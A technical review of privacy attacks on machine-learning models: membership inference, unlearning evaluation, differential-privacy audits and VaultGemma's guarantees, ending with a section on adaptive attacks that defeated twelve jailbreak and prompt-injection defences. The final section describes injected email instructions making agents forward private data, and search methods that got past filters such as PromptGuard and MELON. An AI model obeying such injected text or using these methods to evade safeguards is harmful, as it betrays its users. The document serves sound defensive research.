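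These 2024 results come from one dataset and are lower limits on the leakage, since a better attack could find more. Later researchers have examined the evaluation method and applied the same idea to other models, but the papers discussed below do not re-test the five defences.

### Whether the exposed records matter

One objection is that nobody needs to protect a photograph of a cat labelled "truck". Domingo-Ferrer makes a general version of this argument against canaries.

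Aerni and colleagues reply that the photograph with the 99.9% score occurs naturally in CIFAR-10, and that the canaries only imitate it. Real datasets contain wrong labels and unusual cases. The researchers also deliberately avoided the worst case that a formal guarantee covers, in which an adversary designs the whole dataset. The safety of most other people does not help a person whose record is exposed.

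The reply is convincing for undefended models, where the researchers compared the canaries with natural photographs. It is weaker for the defences, because nobody trained thousands of defended models to check whether any natural photograph is as exposed as the canaries. This matters particularly for the ImageNet canaries, which come from outside the dataset.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, provide evidence from real records rather than planted ones. They used seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and emergency department records, and trained 200 models on random groups of patients from each. For every record, they calculated a separate AUC by comparing the confidence of models trained on it with that of models not trained on it. They gave each patient the highest score among that patient's records, because identifying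 one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data.

Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but in every dataset a small group of patients was highly exposed. This happened even though the researchers had taken steps against overfitting and the models' diagnostic accuracy was close to published results. Taking the highest of many scores inflates the result somewhat. With about 100 models on each side, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance alone could push the highest of several hundred thousand scores to roughly 0.7, but not plausibly to 0.95.

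The share of highly exposed patients grew with model size. On a set of skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but as the models got larger, the share rose to one in 10,000, then one in 1,000, and finally one in ten. The increase was smaller on a much larger set of chest X-rays. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the full dataset. Black patients were 31% more common in that group, and cancer patients 18%.

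Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs. This partly answers the complaint that membership attacks assume implausibly detailed knowledge. Knolle told Physics World that "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning" (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*). The researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026).

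Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models using a single existing reference model, and scored 0.61 and 0.65. These scores are harder to interpret because the members came from one hospital dataset and the non-members from another. The attack may partly have distinguished between the two datasets rather than between images the model had and had not trained on.

### Corrections to the per-record scores

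Per-record scores can also exaggerate the danger. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that testers usually draw every training set from the same fixed pool. Two random halves of one pool overlap a great deal, so the resulting models are more alike than models trained on fresh data would be. The bell curves for models trained on a record and models not trained on it then look too narrow, and the gap between them seems larger than it is.

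If each training set contains *N* of the *N*₊ records in the pool, the variance is multiplied by about 1 − *N*/*N*₊. Using half the pool therefore halves the variance and makes the measured gap in standard deviations too large by a factor of √2. Applying this correction to Knolle and colleagues' threshold would reduce an AUC of 0.95 to about 0.88, and 0.99 to 0.95. If the two curves are equally wide, Aerni and colleagues' 99.9% would fall to about 90%. Fewer patients would then count as almost fully exposed, but the large difference between the average and the worst record would remain.

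Those corrected figures may be too low. Some of the variation between models comes from random choices during training, which the size of the pool doesn't affect. Jälkö and colleagues found that the simple correction sometimes corrects too much, and they recommend estimating the two sources of variation separately when there is enough computing power. Aerni and colleagues found that attacks worked about equally well whether or not the models shared all their other training images, which suggests that random choices in training caused most of the variation in their experiments.

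Jälkö and colleagues found a problem with the averages as well. A single threshold with an overall false positive rate of 1% may wrongly flag some records much more often than that and others almost never. In their tests, this made average exposure look higher than it was. They suggest rescaling each record's scores so that the same threshold gives every record the same false positive rate. They agree with Aerni and colleagues that evaluations should focus on the most exposed records.

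Jebreel and colleagues cite tests from *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) as evidence that LiRA is weaker under realistic conditions. The attacker in those tests had 256 reference models but had to choose a threshold without seeing the target's true members. Aerni and colleagues' true positive rates assume a threshold that gives exactly 0.1% false positives, but a real attacker could only estimate that threshold.

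The records that LiRA flags vary between training runs, but Jebreel and Sánchez found that the ranking of records is more stable. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports similar randomness, as well as disparities between attacks, and proposes combining several attacks to get a fuller picture. This instability is compatible with the 99.9% result because a record with that score is unusual in that the attack identifies it in almost every run.

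Whether an attack meets the 95% precision standard set by Jebreel and colleagues also depends on which records are tested. For DFKD, precision is about 59% using the average figures and about 99% using the figures for planted images. The attack would still fail their test because it requires too much computation, with dozens of reference models needed, and because CIFAR-10 contains no sensitive information.

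### The same problem in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model, for example after someone asks a company to delete their data. Retraining without the record is certain to work but takes too much computation for large models, so inexact methods adjust the existing model instead. To test these methods, an attacker tries to distinguish records the model has unlearned from records that were never in its training data. If unlearning has worked perfectly, the attacker can only guess.

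*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) found that most researchers used population-wide attacks, which apply one rule to all records, such as a single cut-off for the loss. The paper compared the best of these attacks with U-LiRA, a version of LiRA adapted to unlearning. For each record, U-LiRA compares models that learned and then unlearned it with models that never trained on it.

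Researchers trained 256 classifiers on halves of CIFAR-10 and made each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, which produced 10,240 models. Before unlearning, the population-wide attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, SCRUB and SPARSITY, the population-wide attack was right less than 55% of the time. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so where the population-wide attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. Unlearning had removed much of the signal, but less than the population-wide attack's results suggested.

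The weaker attack had effectively passed a positive control, since it matched U-LiRA on models that had not unlearned anything. This showed that it could detect ordinary membership, but not that it could detect the fainter traces left after unlearning. A suitable control would have been a model known to retain a partial trace of the deleted records.

The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, whereas the averaged and planted tests ranked the five defences differently. An attack that needs little compute may therefore help researchers choose between unlearning methods, even if it can't show how much of the data remains exposed.

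The difference was larger for a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 for 15 passes on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones (random strings, made-up personal details and false answers), until it had memorised the invented ones. They then tried to remove each group of invented examples with two simple unlearning methods. Against one method, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for every group except the random strings. Because the test involved heavy memorisation and only 20 target models at a time, it shows that unlearning can fail badly but not how often it does.

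The random strings also show why a record can become exposed again. After two passes of unlearning, the model's loss on them was close to that of a model that had never seen them, and the attack did much worse. Further unlearning raised the loss far above that level, which made the strings easy to recognise again because their loss was now unusually high. Records reach the right level at different times, so a single stopping point will be too early for some and too late for others. Hayes and colleagues tried to stop unlearning each string once its loss was high enough, but the attack was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings still affected the dropped ones.

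Unlearning can also harm people who never asked for deletion. Many methods train the model further on the remaining records, which strengthens its memory of them. With SCRUB and SPARSITY, more than half of those records became easier to identify.

U-LiRA can also produce false null results. It assumes that each record's scores follow a bell curve, but unlearning can distort that shape. For one CIFAR-10 image, U-LiRA was right 50.1% of the time, while a version that made no assumption about the shape was right 55.6%. In an artificial example where the scores had two separate peaks, the figures were 58% and nearly 80%.

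The warning had not changed general practice by mid-2025, when *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) noted that unlearning papers still often reported high protection against privacy attacks. The paper also distinguished whether the model has lost the record from whether an outsider can tell that the record was once there. A single attack score can blur these two questions. The over-processed random strings would do well on the first and badly on the second.

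## Differentially private training: a proved bound and an audit compared

DP-SGD, the method that Aerni and colleagues compared with the five defences, can come with a proof that limits how well any attack can work, if developers add enough noise. Researchers also test models trained with DP-SGD by attacking them, which is called privacy auditing. A proof gives an upper limit on how much a training procedure leaks, an audit gives a lower limit, and the two can be far apart.

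### The definition and the training method

Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by one record. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models, some more probable than others. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how many times more likely any result can become when one record is added or removed. The number δ (delta) allows the probability to exceed that limit by a small amount. If both are 0, the record makes no difference. δ has to be small because a procedure that publishes one random record out of *n* satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*.

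In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of records, calculates a gradient for each one (the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the loss on that record) and moves the parameters by the average. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and so a large effect on the model. DP-SGD, which Liu and Xiong (2025), in *UniAud*, describe along with its common faults, limits that effect in three ways:

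1. The program picks each batch at random, so an outsider doesn't know which steps used a particular record.
2. It clips every gradient to a maximum length *C*. If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. It adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ*C*, where σ is the noise multiplier.

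Clipping limits how much one record can change the model in a step, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each step still reveals a little information about individual records, so developers use an accounting method to combine the privacy losses from all the steps into a total ε.

### The limit on any membership attack

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a model was trained on a certain record. Let *S* be the set of models for which the attacker would answer "member". The probability of landing in *S* is the true positive rate if the record was in the training data and the false positive rate if it was not, so

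true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The bound holds for any attack, including one not yet invented, and even for an attacker who knows every other record. The table gives the limits when δ is small enough to ignore. The last column applies Bayes' rule, with the attacker's odds growing by a factor of at most e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest probability of membership after an attack, starting from 10% |
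|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 7.4% | 45% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At ε = 8, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. The 99.97% comes from applying the definition to the opposite answer, "non-member". This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

A small ε can protect a whole dataset. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, consider a dataset of *n* people with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/(10*n*), and an attacker whose false positive rate is at most 1/(2*n*). The true positive rate for each person is then at most 1.105/(2*n*) + 1/(10*n*), or about 0.65/*n*. Summed over all *n* people, this gives the attacker at most a 65% chance of correctly naming even one of them.

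### Running the inequality backwards

An auditor measures the two rates and solves for ε:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Ignoring δ and sampling error, rates of 4% and 0.1% imply that ε is at least ln 40, or 3.7, and rates of 99.9% and 0.1% imply that it is at least ln 999, or 6.9. Both pairs come from Aerni and colleagues' tests of the same undefended classifiers. The first pair is averaged over all photographs, and the second is for the most exposed photograph. The higher bound applies because ε has to cover every record.

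If the attack does no better than chance, the two rates are equal and the lower limit is ln 1, which is 0. Every procedure has an ε of at least 0, even one that publishes its entire training set, so this result rules out no value of ε. Without a proof, ε could be arbitrarily large. If the developer has also proved that ε is at most 2, the true value lies between 0 and 2.

Sampling error widens the gap between the proved bound and the audit's result. The original audits trained hundreds or thousands of models, half of them with a chosen canary in the training data. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues introduced a method that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains the model and guesses which ones went in. If the procedure satisfies the definition with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1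 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. If 80 guesses out of 100 are right, the 95% lower confidence limit on the true accuracy is about 72%, which implies that ε is at least 0.95. If 58 are right, the lower limit on ε is 0, because random guessing would get at least 58 right about 7% of the time.

The number of trials also limits how high an audit's result can be. Liu and Xiong give a maximum of 5.6 for 1,000 trials. An attacker who makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials could still have a true error rate of about 0.37%, and ln(0.9963/0.0037) is 5.6. So the result of an audit this size would be at most 5.6, even for a model that leaks everything.

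### What separates an audit from a proof

The proof itself may be loose. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, point out that the standard analysis assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model, while most developers release only the final one. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, think the proved limits are probably conservative for similar reasons. But Modi and colleagues note that auditors have come within about 30% of the proved ε under a range of assumptions, in some cases using only the final model. A large gap is therefore at least as likely to come from a weak audit as from a loose proof.

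One weakness of audits is that the auditor may have limited access. In a white-box audit, the auditor sees the noisy gradients from every training step. In a black-box audit, the auditor plants canaries and sees only the final model or its output, as most real attackers would. Black-box audits usually find much less leakage.

Auditors can also waste information they have. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audited an image classifier with a proved ε of 8, using one training run and white-box access. Two earlier methods gave lower limits of about 3.3 and 4.7. Both convert each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, which discards how strong the evidence was. The paper instead fitted one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones, which gave a lower limit of about 6.7. This limit depends on some assumptions about the scores,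 such as that the other records' gradients don't push in a canary's direction. The paper checked these assumptions in its experiments.

This improvement makes audits better at catching software faults. A proof applies to an algorithm, but the program developers run may differ from it. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists errors that researchers have found, including a flawed proof for a standard building block, rounding errors in computer arithmetic and poor handling of random seeds. Liu and Xiong add wrongly scaled noise and faulty clipping. If an audit's lower limit is above the claimed upper limit, the proof or the program must be wrong. Suppose a developer claims an ε of 5, but a fault has left the true value at 8. An audit that finds a lower limit of 6.7 exposes the fault, while one that finds 3.3 or 4.7 appears to confirm the false claim.

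One-run audits have a further problem, which Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, demonstrate with three procedures. If δ is 0, no finite ε covers any of them, yet even the best possible one-run audit does little better than guessing:

- **A procedure that publishes one random record.** It completely exposes that record, but the auditor has to guess about many others and learns nothing about them.
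- **A procedure that publishes the whole dataset with a small probability, and otherwise nothing.** If the probability is 1%, the auditor's expected accuracy is 50.5%, because the single run will almost certainly be a harmless one.
- **A procedure that takes a list of ones and zeros and reports whether the number of ones is odd.** Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the last exactly. The auditor, who has to guess all the entries at once, learns nothing about any of them.

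The third example is an extreme case of interference, in which canaries obscure one another's effects. Interference also happens in ordinary training. If two canaries are similar, training on one lowers the model's loss on the other, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that both were included. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) choose canaries that strongly affect their own scores and barely affect the others', then adjust them further. In their tests on image classifiers, this raised the measured leakage and reduced the computation needed to design canaries by up to a factor of 100.

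Xiang and colleagues showed that one-run audits can come close to the proved limit for several standard ways of adding noise, so some of the earlier gap came from the statistics rather than from using a single run. Auditing with many runs has no such built-in limit. It approaches the true ε for any procedure, given the right pair of datasets and enough runs, but few developers can afford to train a large language model even twice.

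### Better canaries for language models

Developers of large language models have often planted canaries made of random tokens, found that their models memorised few of them, and reported little memorisation. Other researchers have extracted training text from similar models. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that the two groups measured memorisation of different data. Extraction finds the text that a model has memorised best, while random tokens are not necessarily easy to memorise.

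Panda and colleagues built each canary from a stretch of text followed by a secret, usually a single token. They compared random secrets with several alternatives, including the rarest tokens in the dataset, pairs of tokens that seldom occur together, and new tokens that appeared nowhere else in training. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, and training adjusts that list mainly when the token appears. A new token's list therefore changes noticeably if its canary is in the training data.

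They first fine-tuned models without differential privacy, putting ordinary text before the secret and showing each model each canary about once. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, a simple loss attack identified 49.6% of the members among their canaries at a false positive rate of 1%. The same attack identified 4.2% with random canaries, so the whole difference came from the choice of canaries.

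They then audited models trained with DP-SGD at a proved ε of 4, and replaced the ordinary text before the secret with random tokens. In one comparison, this raised the lower limit on ε from 0.63 to 0.84 at 95% confidence. Averaged over several set-ups, canaries with new tokens as secrets gave a lower limit of 0.97 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.09 for random secrets. At 99% confidence, the random secrets gave exactly 0. The better canaries also gave 0 when the model saw each one only about once instead of 100 times, or when the loss covered the whole text rather than just the secret. A tester could therefore have got zero from any of several reasonable-looking choices, although the proved ε was 4 in every run.

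The auditor made 100 guesses. If all had been correct, the lower limit would still have been only 2.99 with 99% confidence, so no attack could have reached 4 in this test, however much the model leaked. The gap between 1 and 4 therefore doesn't show that the proof overstates the leakage by a factor of four.

A canary containing a token that exists nowhere else can check a guarantee that covers every possible record, but it is less suited to estimating everyday risk, because no real person's data would contain such a token. To make canaries closer to real data, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, prompted a language model to write realistic text at a setting that makes its choice of words more random. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on company emails by adjusting a small number of added parameters, these canaries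 were easier to detect than earlier designs. Completely random text can be too strange for that kind of fine-tuning to learn, so the oddest canary isn't always the easiest to detect. Mitchell and colleagues write that withstanding strong attacks gives "increased confidence" that a model is safe to release, which is a much weaker claim than a guarantee.

### How much data an attacker may need

Auditors usually assume that an attacker needs about as much reference data as the developer used for training. In LiRA, for example, all the reference models can train on halves of a single pool, so attacking a model trained on *n* records takes a pool of about 2*n* records, however many reference models the attacker trains.

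Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* that this can be far too little. They studied a simple task in which a developer has *n* records, each a list of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and publishes their average with noise added. Let ρ measure the size of the noise relative to the spread of the data. They proved that when a fully informed attacker can only just succeed, an attacker who has to learn about the population from samples needs on the order of *n* + *n*²ρ² of them. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 250,000 samples for 1,000 records and ρ = 0.5, or 250 times the size of the training set.

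The extra samples help the attacker learn how the different measurements vary together, which is needed to weigh the evidence correctly. If the attacker already knows this, *n* samples or fewer are enough. LiRA and similar attacks use their reference data mainly to decide how high a score should count as evidence of membership. About *n* records are enough for that, so more data wouldn't help them.

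Haghifam and colleagues conclude that current audits may underestimate privacy risk. Their theorem covers estimating averages, not training neural networks, so it doesn't show that a stronger attack on language models exists. It does, however, weaken one argument that no such attack exists. Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA barely improved beyond 64 reference models of each kind, but a plateau like that could reflect a limit of LiRA rather than a lack of further information in the data.

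### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), states that the model was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The report proves that ε is at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The model's general performance is similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. On a set of trivia questions it scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size.

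#### What the proof covers

At ε = 2, the guarantee is very strong for details that nobody could guess. Suppose a single training sequence contains a random ten-digit phone number. A model that had never seen the number would produce it with probability 1 in 10 billion. For VaultGemma, the limit is 7.4 times that, plus δ, or about 1 in 1.2 billion. The guarantee is weaker for membership, where the attacker chooses between only two options. As the table shows, an attack could still raise the probability of membership from 10% to 45%.

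Most of this protection comes from choosing batches at random. VaultGemma's noise multiplier is only 0.61, so in a step that uses a particular sequence, that sequence can push the model further than the noise typically does. But the training dataset contains 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, and an average batch has about 518,000 of them. A given sequence would therefore be used in about 4 of the 100,000 steps, and an attacker wouldn't know which ones. The guarantee therefore depends on the software choosing batches exactly as the proof assumes. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the team first loaded data in uniform batches and then switched to the kind of random sampling that gives the best guarantee.

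VaultGemma's δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences, so δ alone would allow a procedure that publishes one random sequence. DP-SGD doesn't fail this way because its noise makes leaks less likely the larger they are, and for any ε above 2 the proof would give a smaller δ.

The guarantee applies to a single sequence, not to a person, a document or a fact. The developers split long documents across several sequences and sampled some documents up to seven times. Each copy counts as a separate record in the proof, so removing seven copies means applying the definition seven times, which raises the factor from e² to e¹⁴, about 1.2 million. If all seven copies contained the phone number, the limit on producing it would rise to about 1 in 7,000. A more careful analysis might give a lower limit, but any such limit soon becomes meaningless for text that appears on hundreds of web pages.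 Sinha and McKenna acknowledge this, writing that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

#### What the memorisation test adds

The developers also sampled about 1 million passages from the training data. They gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected no memorisation. The non-private Gemma models served as positive controls, because the same kind of test detected some memorisation in all of them, including Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's training data and methods.

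If 1 million independent samples produce no successes, the rule of three puts the memorisation rate below about 3 in a million. If the samples were representative of all 12.7 billion sequences, up to about 38,000 could still have been memorised. The test also measured word-for-word copying, which requires far more memorisation than membership inference does. It would probably have revealed a serious fault, such as missing noise, but might have missed a smaller one that raised ε from 2 to 8. The developers reported no canary audit that could have put a lower limit on ε.

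The proof covers every sequence and every attack, if the software is correct. The test gives some evidence that the software worked. It also covers any repeated text in the sample, for which the proof gives only a weak guarantee.

#### A test on repeated text

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for the text that VaultGemma was most likely to have memorised. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, always with the same continuation. The first column shows how often each model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly on its first attempt, and the second shows how often it did so at least once in five attempts.

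| Model | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |

VaultGemma reproduced about 30% less than either of the other two models. Gemma 2 2B is twice its size, which probably accounts for some of that difference. In one case VaultGemma reproduced the second half of a cryptographic hash, which no model could work out from general patterns.

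Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't contradict Google's guarantee. If the training data contains five copies of a passage, the simple limit rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times the probability for a model that had seen none of them. The researchers could not check whether, or how often, these passages appeared in Google's training data, and they had no comparable model that had definitely never seen them.

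Diwan and colleagues say Google found no memorised text in VaultGemma because random samples consist mostly of text that appears once. That may not be the whole explanation, because the same test found memorised text in Gemma 2. If VaultGemma had memorised 70% as much repeated text as Gemma 2, the test should have found some of it. The Pile passages may have been repeated far more often than anything in Google's sample, but neither team tested this.

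They also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts such as "You can reach Mark at phone number:" and confirmed that two of the completions contained details of real people. They couldn't check the training data, so they say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

A better test would control the number of repeats. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) does this for fine-tuning, using canaries built from 800 different email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated at one of six frequencies, including once and 50 times. The same design in pre-training would show how quickly protection like VaultGemma's fades as the number of copies grows.

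#### How Google described the results

Google based its privacy claim on the proof and reported the memorisation test separately, so it did not present a failed attack as a guarantee. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page is less precise. It describes the training as designed "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples" and adds that it "helps ensure privacy compliance". The first phrase is reasonable if an "example" means one sequence, but many readers will take it to cover any text in the training data. On compliance, the European Data Protection Board's standard for an anonymous model applies to every person in the data, and one person's details may be spread over many sequences.

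### Why a large ε doesn't show that a model leaks

Developers often accept a large ε because a small one lowers accuracy too much. Modi and colleagues cite results for CIFAR-10, where the best private classifier with an ε of about 1 was right 60% of the time. Getting above 80% took an ε of about 8, while non-private models exceed 99%. At ε = 8, the proof offers almost no reassurance, because it rules out only attacks that find more than 99.97% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

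You also can't conclude from an ε of 8 that a model leaks, because 8 is an upper limit and the true value could be anywhere below it. Showing a leak requires a successful attack. In Aerni and colleagues' tests, one version of DP-SGD exposed only 2.7% of planted images despite a practically meaningless guarantee.

For some simple tasks, theory does show that giving up differential privacy for substantially more accuracy makes a real attack possible. Gaucher and colleagues study how to estimate averages when each record has more measurements than there are records. Differentially private methods can reach a certain accuracy on this task, and any substantially more accurate method is open to an attack that will probably identify at least one member of the dataset with very few false positives. No comparable result covers the training of large neural networks.

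Modi and colleagues show how far apart the proved upper limit on ε and the lower limit from an audit can be. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes records that look unusual to the partly trained model, and proved that this leaves the upper limit unchanged. The filter reduced accuracy only slightly, but the lower limit fell to about 0 in a wide range of published audits that plant unusual records (canaries) and inspect only the final model. The filter still reduced the measured leakage when they designed canaries to get past it.

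There are two possible explanations. The filter may make training more private, since a model can't reveal a record it never learned from. Or it may mainly remove the kinds of records that auditors plant, and leave other leaks that current audits don't detect. Modi and colleagues accept both possibilities and say their audit results are not a formal guarantee. They hope auditors will respond with stronger tests and theorists with tighter proofs, either of which could show how much of the gap is real.

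## Twelve jailbreak and prompt-injection defences re-tested

Attackers can misuse a language model in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the model's refusals. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else has hidden instructions in material the model reads. If an assistant summarises a person's inbox, for example, a stranger's email might contain text that makes it forward private messages. The danger is greatest for agents, models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser.

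Developers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have usually tested them by running existing attacks and reporting that these failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve such defences. The developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

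### The precedent in image recognition

Something similar had happened with image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for a person to notice. Around 2018, researchers published many defences that resisted the standard gradient-following attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on gradient masking, which hides damaging changes without removing them. The three researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, under the limits on the attacker that the defences' developers had set.

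One group of defences altered each image before classifying it, for example by compressing it. These alterations have no usable gradient, so the standard attack had no direction to follow. With the best of these defences, the classifier still labelled more than 60% of attacked images correctly. Athalye and colleagues used an approximate gradient for the altering step and averaged over its random choices, and accuracy fell to 0%. Adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to resist, held up best, keeping 47% accuracy under attack.

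Adaptive attacks then became the expected test, but developers often ran them badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences that developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. In the 2025 study, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defences are worse than tests of image defences were a decade earlier.

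### The twelve defences and their original tests

The defences work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is aimed at jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta-SecAlign at prompt injections.
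- Four use a separate program to flag suspicious text: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while reading the untrusted text, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of hidden instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent still takes the same action, the untrusted text probably caused it.

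Researchers had mostly tested defences like these with either a fixed list of prompts that had worked on earlier models or an automatic search for a working prompt. The searches used general-purpose methods that took no account of the defence, and they ran with little computing power.

### How the new attacks worked

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. Each proposes some text, scores its effect on the defended system and uses the score to propose better text. The first follows gradients, which is unreliable for text, and the team used it only on RPO. The second trains a language model to attack, rewarding attempts that come closer to success. The third is a search in which a language model revises the most promising earlier attempts, up to 800 times per scenario. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

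For each defence, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work. They tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, chat and travel bookings. They used 80 scenarios, each combining a user's task with an attacker's, and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

### What the adaptive attacks found

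The table covers the eight defences tested on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with the benchmark. The first three columns of figures are for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, because Meta-SecAlign is itself a modified version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median attempts to first success | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini |
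|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | not applicable |

On other benchmarks, the trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also always got past Data Sentinel, whose developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

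The "near zero" starting point comes from the developers' reports. When Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attack on Gemini, it succeeded between 15% and 28% of the time against five of the defences, compared with 30% when there was no defence. The success rate also varied widely between models. Against Spotlighting, the same attack succeeded 28% of the time on Gemini, 1% on Meta-SecAlign and 0% on GPT-5 Mini.

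On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed in every scenario even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have received a perfect score if tested with that attack on that model. By the rule of three, 80 failures in 80 independent scenarios put the success rate below about 4%. That limit applies only to the fixed attack, and the search attack succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

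Some defences helped. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences made agents no more robust. With 80 scenarios, the drop is nearly four standard errors, too large for the choice of scenarios alone to explain. The experiment needs repeating, though, because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

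### What the contest adds

Participants and the search attack tried the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The 100% figure therefore describes the attackers as a group, who are likely to succeed at least once even if each person's chance is small. Most submissions failed. In the scenario used to test MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model while the defence was running.

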